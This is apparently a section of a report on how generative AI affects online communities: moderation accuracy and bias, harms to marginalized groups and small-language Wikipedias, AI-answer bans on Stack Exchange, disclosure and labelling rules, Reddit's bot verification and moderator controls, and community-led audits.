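Fontana and colleagues' study gives some idea of how well a language model can judge content, although its task was to recognize sexualized images. The model flagged 2,643 conversations, and the human reviewer confirmed 1,526 (58%). A test on 200 conversations suggested that it missed very few. This is good for finding cases for a person to check, but if the model had been allowed to remove posts by itself, it would have deleted 1,117 conversations that the reviewer cleared. The right answer wasn't always obvious, since three researchers who labelled the same 200 conversations disagreed about some of them, including whether certain images were intimate.

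### What automated moderation wrongly removes

Errors matter more when they repeatedly affect the same people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with other tweets. The bias came partly from the people who labelled the tweets. Labellers were less likely to mark a tweet as offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in African American English.

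A language model that can weigh context ought to do better than those older classifiers. Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024) tested this for slurs that LGBTQ+ people have reclaimed in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. They wrote 109 templates that use a slur without intent to insult, and asked gender-queer people how harmful each text would be depending on its author. Five language models then judged the same texts.

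The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that were harmful with the share of harmful texts that the model flagged. A perfect score is 1. All five models scored lowest, at 0.24 or below, on texts that showed signs of coming from a member of the group the slur targets, the people with the best claim to use the word.

The texts came from templates rather than live forums, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how often Rules Hub would make this mistake. The difficulty is likely to persist in some form, because a sentence with a reclaimed slur can look identical whether a friend or an enemy wrote it, and often only the writer's history or the setting tells them apart. The moderator who had to judge the words "I'm a real woman" solved that problem by looking up where else the writer had posted. Any tool that did the same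 would need to infer members' identities, which angered r/changemyview's members when the Zurich researchers did it.

### What automated moderation fails to see

Moderation software can also let through material that members of a group immediately recognize as demeaning. *Harm is not Universal*, a July 2026 study by Xu, Thieme and colleagues at Microsoft Research, tested this with AI-generated pictures of people who are blind or have low vision and of people with dwarfism.

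The researchers listed six kinds of harm for each group with the help of disability experts, academics with long-standing ties to each community. For blind people, these included unrealistic or mechanical eyes and blindfolds worn during everyday activities. For people with dwarfism, they included adults who look like children and people who appear as fantasy characters. Two disability organizations helped check and refine the guidelines.

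They then took 400 descriptions from each community, in which members had written how they would like to appear in daily life. Three image generators each made a picture from every description, 2,400 in all. Nobody had asked for anything offensive. Two standard safety detectors rated every picture safe, but the experts found harm in 32.2% of the pictures of blind people and 37.5% of those of people with dwarfism.

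The study then gave AI models the guidelines and asked them to find the harmful pictures. The table shows the best model's F1 score under each approach. The score for flagging everything isn't from the study but follows from the share of pictures that were harmful.

| Approach | Blind or low vision | Dwarfism |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Flag every picture | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Give a general model the written guidelines | 0.35 | 0.57 |
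| Add a few labelled examples | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Turn the guidelines into yes-or-no questions | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Retrain a small model on fewer than 100 examples | 0.48 | 0.59 |

With written guidelines alone, six of the ten general models, including GPT-5, scored close to zero, finding almost none of the harmful pictures. Breaking the guidelines into questions worked much better for dwarfism, perhaps because questions such as whether an adult looks like a child have clear answers. For pictures of blind people, no approach did noticeably better than flagging everything, although the models did choose which pictures to flag. By comparison, detectors of general harms, such as violence, score about 0.9.

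The results suggest that any tool that enforces written rules may miss a harm even when a community has described it precisely. But the study covered pictures, not posts, and only two communities. Newer models probably do better. The experts agreed closely with each other about dwarfism but less closely about blindness (0.97 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so the low score for blindness may partly reflect pictures that are hard for anyone to judge.

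More labelled pictures improved a retrained model's results for dwarfism, where it scored above 0.8 with 600 examples, but barely improved them for blindness. When the researchers added or removed one kind of harm, the retrained models' scores for the other kinds also shifted by roughly 16% to 29% on average, even though the definitions of those harms had not changed.

Xu and colleagues leave open who should decide what counts as harm to a community. Experts did most of the labelling on community members' behalf, to spare them from seeing many demeaning pictures. In a subreddit that uses Rules Hub, the moderators decide what counts as harm when they write the rule, and in a general forum they may not know anyone who is blind or has dwarfism.

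## Are marginalized and peripheral communities harmed more?

Women, disabled people, racial minorities and people in recovery from addiction appear in many of the cases so far, but so do cryptocurrency traders, historians and a volunteer who maintains charting software. A list of cases can't show that marginalized or peripheral communities come off worse than others. The argument that they do has four premises:

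- These communities meet more abuse and misuse.
- They depend more on members' real, shared experience.
- They have fewer moderators and worse tools.
- They have less say over the features that platforms add.

Harm can be unequal in three ways. Abuse may reach some communities more often (unequal exposure), the same event may do them more damage (unequal effect), or they may be less able to do anything about it (unequal power to respond). A community can face one of these without the others, and the evidence is much better for some kinds than for others.

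### Who meets more abuse and misuse?

There is good evidence that women and second-language writers are more exposed to harm from generative AI. Women were the main targets of Grok's sexualized pictures, and several AI detectors wrongly flagged second-language writers more often than native speakers. The same claim about Black and LGBTQ+ people is an extrapolation from older abuse, such as the Twitch hate raids.

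Peripheral communities may be harmed less than large ones. A promoter or propagandist wants readers, so a forum with 30 million members is a better target than one with 300. Large subreddits are the most likely to have AI rules, which fits this explanation, though they have other reasons to write them. But obscurity doesn't protect a community from outsiders who want to add content to it rather than sell something to its members, and small-language Wikipedias attract such outsiders.

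### Does fake or flattened content do them more damage?

Keith Haring, an American artist who died of AIDS, left one of his last works, *Unfinished Painting*, incomplete to represent lives cut short by the disease. In late 2023, someone posted a version completed with generative AI, which drew a sharp backlash. Someone who doesn't know the history would see only added paint, but the AI had filled in the empty space that gave the work its meaning for people who lost friends to AIDS.

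Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, use this case to introduce interviews with 15 queer artists in the United States, whose work ranged from fan fiction to ceramics. Eight never used generative AI, six rarely did and one sometimes did. Nine disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it. They said their art connects people and generative AI cuts those connections, partly because they thought it helped companies exploit workers. A few saw some use for it, for example in the strangeness of surreal generated images.

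Refusing AI can also harm the community. Taylor and colleagues cite fan-fiction writers who removed their public stories to keep them out of training data, and others who wrote sexual stories to spoil that data. When a writer takes a story down, other fans can no longer read it, and the AI company loses only a tiny amount of text.

The interviews explain why some queer artists refuse AI, but they can't show that queer artists refuse it more than others do. The researchers recruited volunteers through Reddit and Twitter and interviewed no comparison group, and many artists who aren't queer object to AI on similar grounds.

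An oversimplified account may also do more harm where people have few others to compare it with. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawai'i. In one example from the paper, ChatGPT described Captain Cook's visit as a welcome followed by growing tension and a tragic death. It left out that Cook had tried to kidnap a ruling chief and that the crew had brought diseases that killed thousands of Hawaiians. The paper also cites earlier research which found that AI models mistranslate traditional Hawaiian stories, which pass moral lessons between generations. A clumsy summary of an English novel does less harm, because the novel and plenty of commentary on it are easy to find.

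The claim that generative AI harms marginalized and peripheral communities more than others is still mostly an inference. Studies of recovery forums and support groups show that members value real experience, so it is reasonable to expect that they lose more when someone fakes it. Testing this would require exposing a support group and, say, a gardening forum to the same amount of AI content and comparing the effects, which none of the studies covered so far did.

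### Does disliking AI mean being harmed by it?

People sometimes cite attitude surveys as evidence of uneven harm. The University of Michigan's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 742 people about AI's effect on their lives and work. Nonbinary and transgender participants had the most negative views. Women were less positive than men. Disabled participants, especially those who were neurodivergent or had a mental health condition, were less positive than nondisabled ones.

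The university calls the survey nationally representative. Haimson (2025), who led the research, explains in *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* that the team added extra trans, nonbinary, disabled and racial minority participants to a representative sample. This makes comparisons between groups more reliable, but an unadjusted average of all 742 people would not represent the country's population.

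Black participants were more positive about AI than white participants, which Haimson found surprising given the long record of racial bias in hiring software and surveillance. Similarly, in *From tools to thieves* (2025), non-white participants trusted AI more and were more willing to adopt it, while women trusted it less. Attitudes toward AI therefore don't simply track harm, or Black participants would have been among the most negative. Haimson suggests their answers may reflect a pragmatic or hopeful openness to AI rather than good experiences with it.

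People's attitudes toward AI also don't fully predict whether they use it. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026), a Pew Research Center article, reports that by October 2026 men and women were about equally likely to use chatbots, though men used them more often and women were more skeptical of AI's impact on their lives. The surveys were about AI in general, so they don't show what people think of a specific feature, such as a summary button on their favorite forum. Still, they give platforms a reason to expect that members of trans or disability forums will be less receptive to an AI feature than members of other forums.

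### One editor for a whole language

Small communities have fewer moderators, but they can have more per member. In 2025, r/science had roughly one moderator for every 23,000 members. A support group with 5,000 members and two moderators would have about nine times as many per member. The number of moderators matters less than whether someone is available who knows enough to judge a doubtful post.

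On September 12, 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close Greenlandic Wikipedia. According to a committee member's comment, reposted in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed to the site in two decades. Most of the articles were short or unintelligible. Machine-generated text, first from experimental Greenlandic translators and later from tools such as Google Translate, was often nonsense that could misrepresent the language. One active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had to find and delete it. Any articles worth keeping would move to the Incubator, Wikimedia's site for trial editions.

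Larger editions have many more people to share such work. In February 2026, 316 editors voted on whether German Wikipedia should ban text that a language model had written or edited, and 208 were in favor, according to The Decoder. The ban covers discussion pages as well as articles but makes an exception for translation. The German and English editions can both make that exception because they have editors to check translations. Large editions still run into trouble. *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a report that editors noticed errors in several paid contributors' AI translations and restricted those contributors.

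Greenlandic Wikipedia's shortage of editors, which the committee traced back two decades, was not caused by AI, but AI made it matter more. An edition with 200 decent pages can do without editors until strangers are able to add fluent-looking pages in a language they don't speak. Then it needs people to check new pages. The committee also wrote of a risk to the language, but nobody measured how many readers the bad pages had misled.

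### Can bad pages train the next translator?

For many small languages, Wikipedia is one of the few public collections of text, so companies and researchers use it to train language software. This could create a loop in which poor machine translations fill a Wikipedia, new translation software is trained on those pages, and people use that software to write more of them. The evidence differs for each step.

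Machine-made text has entered Wikipedia. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked who had created the articles on the topics it studied. Bots or Wikipedia's own translation tool accounted for 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), 15% of Hindi articles and 13% of Vietnamese articles. The share was 7% or less in most European editions, but the study checked only about 15 topics in each of those, so a single article could raise the share from 0% to 7%. These figures don't measure quality, since a careful person may have corrected a translation before publishing it.

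Software developers have also trained models on such pages. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) cleaned every non-English edition with the filters that developers normally use on messy web pages. Removing text in the wrong alphabet, exact copies and near-copies eliminated 29% of all articles. Some of the largest editions were among the worst cases.

| Edition | Articles before filtering | Removed as copies |
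|---|---|---|
| Cebuano (a language of the Philippines) | 6.1 million | 80% |
| Swedish | 2.6 million | 47% |
| Dutch | 2.1 million | 35% |
| Vietnamese | 1.3 million | 58% |
| Yorùbá | 33,819 | almost 60% |

The Yorùbá figure counts only exact copies, while the others count near-copies. Many of the Yorùbá pages contained a single word meaning "Reference." In Dagbani, a language of Ghana, 48 articles about different places had identical text. Simple bots filling in templates caused most of this duplication, a problem much older than generative AI.

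Tatariya and colleagues then trained language models on the original text and on the cleaned text. The models trained on the cleaned text did about as well or better, even though they had less of it, and the gains were largest for the lowest-quality editions. So bad pages can make language models worse, at least when the pages are copies or in the wrong alphabet. The experiment doesn't directly test mistranslated pages, because the filters couldn't catch nonsense in the right alphabet, which was the problem in Greenlandic.

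The last link, from a poor translator back to more poor pages, is plausible but is an inference, because nobody has traced a mistranslation from a Wikipedia page into a translator and out again. Developers could also break the loop by filtering more carefully or finding other text. Deleting the bad pages is only a partial fix, because developers train on saved copies of Wikipedia, and copies saved before the deletion still contain those pages.

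Small languages also have worse tools for finding the problem. Tatariya and colleagues sorted text by writing system because most software that can recognize all of Wikipedia's languages was trained on Wikipedia. When they tried using such software to remove English passages, it labeled some creole and pidgin text as English. A volunteer who relied on it could have deleted text written in the edition's own language.

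### Small editions that do well

Small language editions aren't always poor in quality. Tatariya and colleagues placed 113 of the languages with the least available text in their top quality tier, and Cebuano in the bottom one. They infer that dedicated volunteers look after these small editions, though some may have passed the quality filters only because bot operators never bothered to flood them. Either way, the figures count against a general claim that peripheral communities fare worse.

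Korean Wikipedia is the best example of a community deciding for itself how to use AI. It had long had too few editors to do the translation they wanted, so one of them, with support from the local Wikimedia organization, built a tool called WikiVault. The tool translates an English article, swaps in the matching Korean links and templates, and shows both versions side by side for the editor to correct. It can also draft a short article from web sources. Edits made with the tool carry a public tag so that other editors can find and check them.

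*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studied WikiVault's first ten months. Only 55 editors used it, most of them experienced, but their work with it made up 11.1% of new articles and 27.0% of all added content. The articles were longer than comparable ones and attracted more readers.

Editors using WikiVault produced articles faster than the community could review them, so they organized extra reviews and eventually limited the tool's use. WikiVault also imported English Wikipedia's choices about which facts to include and how to present them. Some editors responded by rewriting the imported material and putting more work into Korean subjects that had no English article to translate.

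Song and colleagues interviewed ten people who had used WikiVault, so their study leaves out editors who disliked it enough to avoid it. Korean Wikipedia may have fared better than Greenlandic Wikipedia because it had experienced editors, because language models have vastly more Korean text to learn from and so produce better translations, or both.

### Who decides about new features?

Moderators have little say over AI features on commercial platforms, but this seems to be true of large communities as well as small ones. No subreddit, including r/FamilyMedicine, could switch off Reddit Answers, while Facebook group administrators could switch off Meta AI in groups of any size.

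Small communities may be harmed more because platforms can more easily ignore their complaints. A large subreddit can make the news by threatening to go private, which a group with 300 members probably can't do. Platforms have put advertisers ahead of minorities before. For example, Taylor and colleagues cite research on moderation rules that drove writers of sexual fan fiction, many of them LGBTQ+, from mainstream sites, and some of these writers built their own. To test whether platforms respond less to small communities' complaints about AI features, researchers would have to compare responses to similar requests from communities of different sizes, but companies rarely publish such requests.

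Wikipedia's editions have much more formal power because each writes its own rules, but that power does little good without people to use it. No edition can stop a stranger from pasting in text translated elsewhere with Google Translate. Inuit developers also want to control the translation software itself. Baker (2026), in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*, reports that they think tools for Inuktitut, an Inuit language, must stay community-owned to counter malicious uses of AI.

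The best-supported kind of inequality for peripheral communities is unequal power to respond, at least for shortages of skilled people. The claim that platforms listen to these communities less is mostly inferred.

### Where AI helps

The same communities may have the most to gain. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automatic article writing, argues that writing tools would clearly benefit editors in lower-resourced languages, who struggle partly because they have few sources in their own language. Most of the research it covers tested such tools only in English.

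The clearest benefit for individuals is help with language, which even some moderators who banned AI posts acknowledged. Taylor and colleagues cite research finding that disabled artists use generative AI to help with writing and to work in media they couldn't otherwise use, while weighing its use against their own ethical objections.

Some people also have no community to ask. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) examines why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for advice about health and relationships. A teenager who can't safely be seen in a gay forum may be able to ask a chatbot in private. The advice may still be flawed. The study cites an audit that found language models can seem supportive of trans people while repeating subtler prejudices.

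AI writing help can also bring people in before they are ready. Song and colleagues describe earlier research in which AI made it easier for newcomers to start hard Wikipedia tasks, but they still had to judge the quality of the results, which only experienced editors had learned to do.

The evidence of benefit is about as thin as the evidence of unequal effects. It is mostly people's accounts of their own AI use, and much of it comes from artists and Wikipedia editors. It doesn't show how many disabled or second-language members post in forums but would have stayed silent without AI.

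### Why "no significant difference" means little here

Only a few experiments have checked whether AI tools affect groups differently. Møller and colleagues' 680-person study of discussion tools found only minor differences by age, gender, sex, education or politics, none statistically significant. The researchers attribute the lack of significance to small groups, and the sample size supports that explanation, so the result is not strong evidence that the tools affect everyone alike.

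In the experiment, a chat assistant lengthened people's comments by about 10 words on average. If it added 12.5 words for men and 7.5 for women (invented numbers), the difference between the two effects, called an interaction, would be 5 words, or half the average effect.

To estimate the average effect, researchers compare everyone who had the tool with everyone who didn't. If N people are split evenly and σ measures how much individuals vary, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is 2σ/√N. To estimate the interaction, they estimate the effect separately for men and for women, each from half the people, and subtract one from the other. Both estimates are noisier, and subtracting combines their noise, so the standard error doubles to 4σ/√N.

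The researchers are therefore looking for a difference between men and women that is half as big as the average effect and measured with twice the error. Relative to its error, the difference is a quarter as large. Errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the difference as reliably takes 4 × 4 = 16 times as many people. An experiment that needed 500 people to detect the average effect would need 8,000 to detect the difference.

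That is the best case, because there are about as many men as women. If a group makes up a share p of participants, the multiple is 4 ÷ (p × (1 − p)).

| Group's share of participants | How many times the sample |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 |
| 20% | 25 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 5% | 84 |

Møller and colleagues tested each tool with about 130 people. A group that makes up 5% of the population would have contributed six or seven of them. The result is weak evidence against a very large difference between men and women, which might have shown up in a sample this size. They didn't test for differences by race, disability or first language.

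Researchers can do better without recruiting tens of thousands of people. Haimson's team recruited extra members of small groups for its survey, and an experiment on forum tools could do the same. If half the participants wrote in a second language, the multiple for the required sample size would fall from 84 to 16. Each person could also take part in some discussions with the tool and some without it. Comparing people with themselves would remove much of the variation between individuals, and Møller and colleagues' participants already had three discussions each.

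## What can communities and platforms do about it?

Most remedies shift work or risk from one group to another. When a forum bans AI posts, readers see fewer of them, but moderators have more to check and some honest writers face false accusations. A community therefore has to consider who takes on the work or risk, as well as whether the remedy is effective.

### Do bans on AI answers work?

Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, had nearly 180 question-and-answer sites in April 2023, on subjects from programming to the arts. By then, 18 of them had banned AI-generated answers, so researchers can compare those sites with the rest.

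Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, found that the bans backfired. They used generalized synthetic control, which estimates the trends shared by sites without a ban and how strongly each banning site had followed those trends beforehand, then predicts what would have happened there without the ban. Compared with that prediction, the banning sites had fewer questions and answers, of lower quality, and resolved fewer questions. Wang and Zheng suggest that human answers that were even worse on average replaced some of the AI answers, and that the shortage of good answers then discouraged people from asking, especially people with good questions.

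Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, found nearly the opposite for questions, with sites receiving 13% more after a ban. They matched 15 sites that had banned AI answers with 85 similar sites that hadn't, and compared weekly activity until April 2023 using difference-in-differences. A typical site in the sample got about 15 questions a week, so the increase was roughly two a week.

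Answers came more slowly, though. The share of questions with an accepted answer (one the asker has marked as solving the problem) within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from about 16.7%. Ma and colleagues found both changes only on sites about the arts, culture, daily life and professions, and no significant effect on science and technology sites.

*Unraveling the Impact* compares Stack Overflow with r/AskProgramming, a subreddit for programming questions.

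| Study | Comparison | Questions after the ban | Answers after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zheng | Stack Exchange sites with and without a ban | Fewer and worse | Fewer and worse |
| *Unraveling the Impact* | Stack Overflow and r/AskProgramming | Fewer | Fewer, but longer and with more upvotes |
| Ma and colleagues | 15 sites with a ban and 85 similar ones | 13% more | As many per question, but slower to solve the problem |

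The disagreement may come largely from Stack Overflow, which Ma and colleagues say dominates Wang and Zheng's data. Ma and colleagues' own sample can't have included it, because the busiest site in that sample received about 525 questions in a week, while Stack Overflow was getting around 25,000.

The effect of a ban is also hard to measure on Stack Overflow, because its ban came only days after ChatGPT's release. A comparison with Reddit can't separate the effects of the two events, since Reddit's programming forums held steady in Burtch and colleagues' study while Stack Overflow shrank. Some of the decline that researchers attribute to the ban could therefore have come from people taking their questions to ChatGPT.

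*Unraveling the Impact* gives some further support for its finding about longer answers. It includes a check against Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and an experiment with 440 people, who made more effort to show what they knew when a site restricted AI.

Ma and colleagues' result has weaknesses too. Moderators chose whether to ban AI, and sites with unusually committed members may have been more likely both to ban it and to grow. The researchers checked that the two groups of sites were similar beforehand, but some sites had only a few weeks of data before their ban. The results also reflect the language models of early 2023.

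### Bans and the reasons for them

The sites that banned AI worried about unreliable answers, plagiarism and the loss of contact with real people. Wang and Zheng's findings are evidence against banning AI to improve answers. The higher votes reported in *Unraveling the Impact* support such a ban, although votes are only a rough measure of correctness.

A ban meant to protect human contact needs a different measure of success. Ma and colleagues found that after a ban, people asked more questions on subjects where AI was less reliable and where they expected more social interaction. They also wrote longer posts that showed more effort. This suggests that some members wanted to hear from people and came back when a site promised it. On r/WritingPrompts, where members are supposed to practise writing, getting fewer stories wouldn't mean that the ban had failed.

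Bans seem to reduce AI text. Ma and colleagues ran a detector on 230,000 answers and flagged 3.6% as AI-generated. The flagged share fell sharply on sites after a ban and rose slightly elsewhere. But moderators also used detectors to decide what to remove, so both they and the study may have missed some AI answers.

Enforcing rules on AI text mainly burdens moderators and innocent people whose writing looks suspicious. Lloyd and colleagues cite research that links moderation to significant stress and burnout, and AI text adds work that software can't do alone. On Stack Exchange, people who break the ban risk suspension. Wikipedia's guideline reduces the risk of unfair punishment by requiring evidence beyond writing style.

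Stack Exchange has also tried a compromise called Answer Assistant. An AI drafts an answer, and the site hides it until members have checked and edited it, according to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*. The trial began only on sites whose moderators had agreed to it. Readers should see fewer unchecked errors, but volunteers have to do the checking, and they may find it duller than writing their own answers.

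### Asking people to disclose AI

Disclosure rules let people use AI as long as they disclose it. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, examined the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms, collected between April and June 2025. Twenty-seven of the platforms explained how they govern AI content.

| What the platform does | Platforms out of 40 |
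|---|---|
| Applies its existing rules, such as those against impersonation, to AI content | 25 |
| Asks users to disclose AI content, or labels it | 18 |
| Limits how people can earn money from AI content | 6 |
| Restricts AI content that breaks no other rule | 5 |

Only four of the platforms put the main points on a single policy page. On the others, users have to piece the rules together from help pages, terms of service and company blogs. The study covers the platforms' written rules, which may differ from what they enforce. Smaller sites may also have different rules.

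Only nine platforms defined AI-generated content or related terms, and their definitions differ. TikTok's covers any image, video or audio generated or modified by machine learning. Pixiv, an art-sharing site, counts only work produced entirely or mostly by AI. A hand-drawn picture with a background tidied using AI would therefore be AI content by TikTok's definition but not by Pixiv's. Users need to know a site's definition to interpret a missing label.

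Disclosure rules can also put honest members at a disadvantage. The experiments described earlier had mixed results on whether disclosure lowers trust, and Gao and colleagues cite research in which labels sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. But Zhu and Molnar found that people who were told nothing about AI rated an email almost as well as people who were sure a person had written it. If forum readers react the same way, members who admit using AI lose some goodwill that they would have kept by saying nothing. r/CryptoCurrency had a disclosure rule, and many authors ignored it until members voted for a ban.

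Labels are also less useful to readers when only some members comply. In a hypothetical forum, AI wrote 100 of 1,000 posts, and 40 of those are labelled. Of the 960 unlabelled posts, 60 (about 6%) are still AI-written, compared with 10% if nobody had labelled anything. Readers have only slightly less reason to doubt an unlabelled post, and the members who labelled their posts honestly bear all the drawbacks.

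### What the law requires of labels

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark output in a machine-readable form and to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally must disclose it. The Act's duties on users don't cover personal, non-professional activity, so it doesn't require a member who pastes a chatbot's reply into a hobby forum to say so.

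The Act, as passed in 2024, set these duties to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies until February 2027 to mark the output of systems already on the market, so the original date may no longer hold for those systems.

Gao and colleagues describe China as the only country with nationwide rules requiring labels on every kind of AI content in any public online space. These rules cover forum posts, which the European duties mostly don't. But moderators who want to enforce them still have to recognize unlabelled AI text, and a machine-readable mark doesn't help if the writer retypes the words.

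### Checking that an account belongs to a person

On March 25, 2026, Reddit announced measures against bots under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)," according to PPC Land. Accounts that use permitted automation now carry an "App" label. Reddit asks other accounts to verify that a human runs them only if they behave suspiciously, for example by posting too fast. It may restrict accounts that fail the check, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. In September, it stopped recommending accounts that hadn't responded to such a request, according to Releasebot.

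The usual proof is a passkey, a login credential on a phone or computer that the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN, without giving a name. Reddit admits that a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something," as quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. One person could pass the check for many accounts and then let software write every post, so the Zurich researchers could have verified their accounts this way.

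Verification also doesn't address AI text that people post themselves. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, called such writing annoying but said the company's current focus was on whether a live human was behind each account. Subreddits that object to AI text still have to find it on their own.

Stronger checks could catch more impostors, but they require more personal information. Reddit has considered World ID, which uses biometrics to establish that someone is human. Reddit ranks government ID last for privacy and security, but says that countries such as the United Kingdom and Australia require it to use such checks.

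### The risk to people who need a pseudonym

Reddit says no verification system it uses will reveal a person's real identity to Reddit, or their username to the company doing the check (Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*). But communities that depend on pseudonyms have previously resisted mandatory ID checks, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*.

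A married man who has told nobody that he is gay, except the members of one subreddit, would have little to fear from a passkey, because it stays on his phone and contains no name. A request for his driving license might be enough to make him leave. He can't check whether the system really keeps his name and username apart, and if it failed he could lose his marriage or his job. Someone who uses a forum for HIV, addiction or domestic violence could reason the same way. This is an inference from what these people have at stake, and a company could test it by comparing the share of members who abandon a verification check on such forums with the share who do so elsewhere.

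The same man could also benefit from verification, since AI accounts can pose as closeted men in his subreddit, as the Zurich accounts posed as survivors. A weak check protects his identity but lets more impostors in.

People who dictate posts, use software to cope with a disability or paste in text prepared elsewhere might also post in patterns that resemble automation. Reddit says that checks will be rare, but even if they are rare across the whole site, they may not be rare for disabled members.

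### Closing the site to scrapers

Reddit plans to become a mainly logged-in site, partly to stop scraping, the automatic collection of posts. It will begin testing the change outside the United States, and people who follow a link from a search engine will still see the linked post, according to Fischer (2026) in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*.

Users won't have to give their real names. But Reddit learns more about the interests of people who log in, and Huffman said this would help it target ads. Reddit also recommends communities based on people's activity unless they opt out. On a shared family tablet, a recommendation for a coming-out forum could reveal what a teenager has been reading. Reddit is relaunching an incognito mode in its app that keeps browsing separate from the account, but people can't comment while using it.

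Volunteers also lose tools. On November 13 Reddit ended its RSS feeds, which let other programs follow new posts, and told users there was no replacement (Constantin, 2026, *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*). Moderators can get common alerts through another app. Reddit is also moving bots to its own developer platform, and on January 12, 2027 it will start cutting off those whose makers haven't registered or replied to it. A subreddit that relies on an abandoned bot to filter spam could lose it. Protecting members' posts from AI companies may therefore leave their forum more exposed to spam.

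### What moderators can switch off

Moderators' control over AI features and recommendations varies from one feature to the next.

| Feature | What moderators can do |
|---|---|
| Reddit's Rules Hub | Decide whether to use it, and whether it flags or removes posts |
| Recommending small subreddits to members of larger ones | Switch it off, but it is on by default |
| Reddit Answers | Nothing, as of October 2025 |
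| Meta AI in Facebook groups | Switch it off, as of April 2024 |
| Stack Exchange's Answer Assistant | Decide whether their site joins the trial |

Reddit moderators have the most control over tools that work inside their forum, such as Rules Hub, which Horne reports is optional. They have less control over features that use members' words elsewhere, such as Reddit Answers. 404 Media found that moderators couldn't opt out of Reddit Answers at the time of the heroin case.

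Reddit has kept adding such features. In September 2026 it expanded a test that highlights product names in conversations. Tapping one opens an AI summary of Reddit users' comments about the product, with direct quotations and sometimes a link to buy it. In October it began testing AI summaries of trending topics. Reddit's notes on these tests, which Releasebot reproduces, mention no setting for moderators. A member who described how a skin cream helped after chemotherapy may now find their words quoted in a summary that resembles an advertisement.

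Default settings matter because volunteer moderators don't always follow announcements. When Reddit began recommending small subreddits to members of larger related ones, several moderators argued that Reddit should ask first (PiunikaWeb (2026)). A hobby forum may welcome the new visitors, but a support group whose moderators missed the news would have to deal with strangers before anyone found the setting to turn the recommendations off.

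Letting moderators decide whether to allow AI summaries also leaves other members without a say, including those who would never have posted if they had expected strangers to read their words. Platforms could let individuals exclude their own posts, but a summary might then quote only one side of a conversation.

### Audits by the people affected

Members of a group can also examine AI systems themselves. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, describe a 90-minute workshop that the organization Queer in AI ran at EurIPS 2025, an AI conference. The 16 participants were queer people who worked in AI research or policy but had no training in auditing. Groups of four each examined one type of system:

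- a mental-health chatbot for queer youth;
- a free chatbot that pays for itself with personalized ads;
- software that removes "sexually explicit" images from social media;
- the labelling of hateful posts by paid workers, whose labels train moderation software.

Each group had 30 minutes to list harms on a worksheet, sorted into four kinds: what the system produces or removes, the behavior it encourages, the connections it makes or breaks, and the terms people must accept to use it. For each kind, participants considered five stages of development, from defining the problem to evaluating the result. The groups then compared their findings.

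The group that examined image removal objected most to the definition of "sexually explicit." Outsiders can't find out who decided on it or whose standards it reflects, so a drag performer whose picture is removed has no basis for an appeal. Participants expected performers to start censoring themselves, and asked for a way to report wrong removals and get a prompt reply.

In all four cases, participants traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected data. An audit that only tests a finished product with prepared questions probably wouldn't examine those decisions. The groups also saw possible benefits in AI. Those who discussed the mental-health chatbot acknowledged that it might do more good than harm for someone who has no accepting therapist nearby or can't safely see one.

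The evidence that such audits work is thin, as Pranav and colleagues acknowledge. The participants were AI professionals from one conference, so other queer people might notice different problems. They discussed descriptions of systems, not real products. The shared worksheet may have steered the groups toward similar conclusions. Above all, nobody ran an ordinary audit of the same systems, so the workshop can't show that participants found anything such an audit would miss. The Microsoft study of AI-generated pictures is better evidence on this point, because disability experts found harm in about a third of the pictures that standard detectors had rated safe.

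The two approaches could be combined. In an audit of Reddit Answers like the one by Goyal and colleagues, members of a transgender or disability subreddit could write the questions they would really ask and then judge the answers.

Audits require work from the people they are supposed to help. Participants who discussed data labelling pointed out that queer workers spend their days reading hatred aimed at people like themselves. Volunteers who audit a harassment filter would have to read the same kind of material, probably unpaid. They also cannot make a company act on what they find.

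### Where the remedies conflict

Some remedies conflict with each other. Banning AI removes the incentive to disclose its use, because anyone who does so is admitting to a violation. A disclosure rule makes sense only where members will tolerate what people disclose. Some forums ban AI-written posts but allow disclosed help with grammar or translation. Their moderators then have to judge how much help a post received, which is harder than judging whether AI was involved at all.

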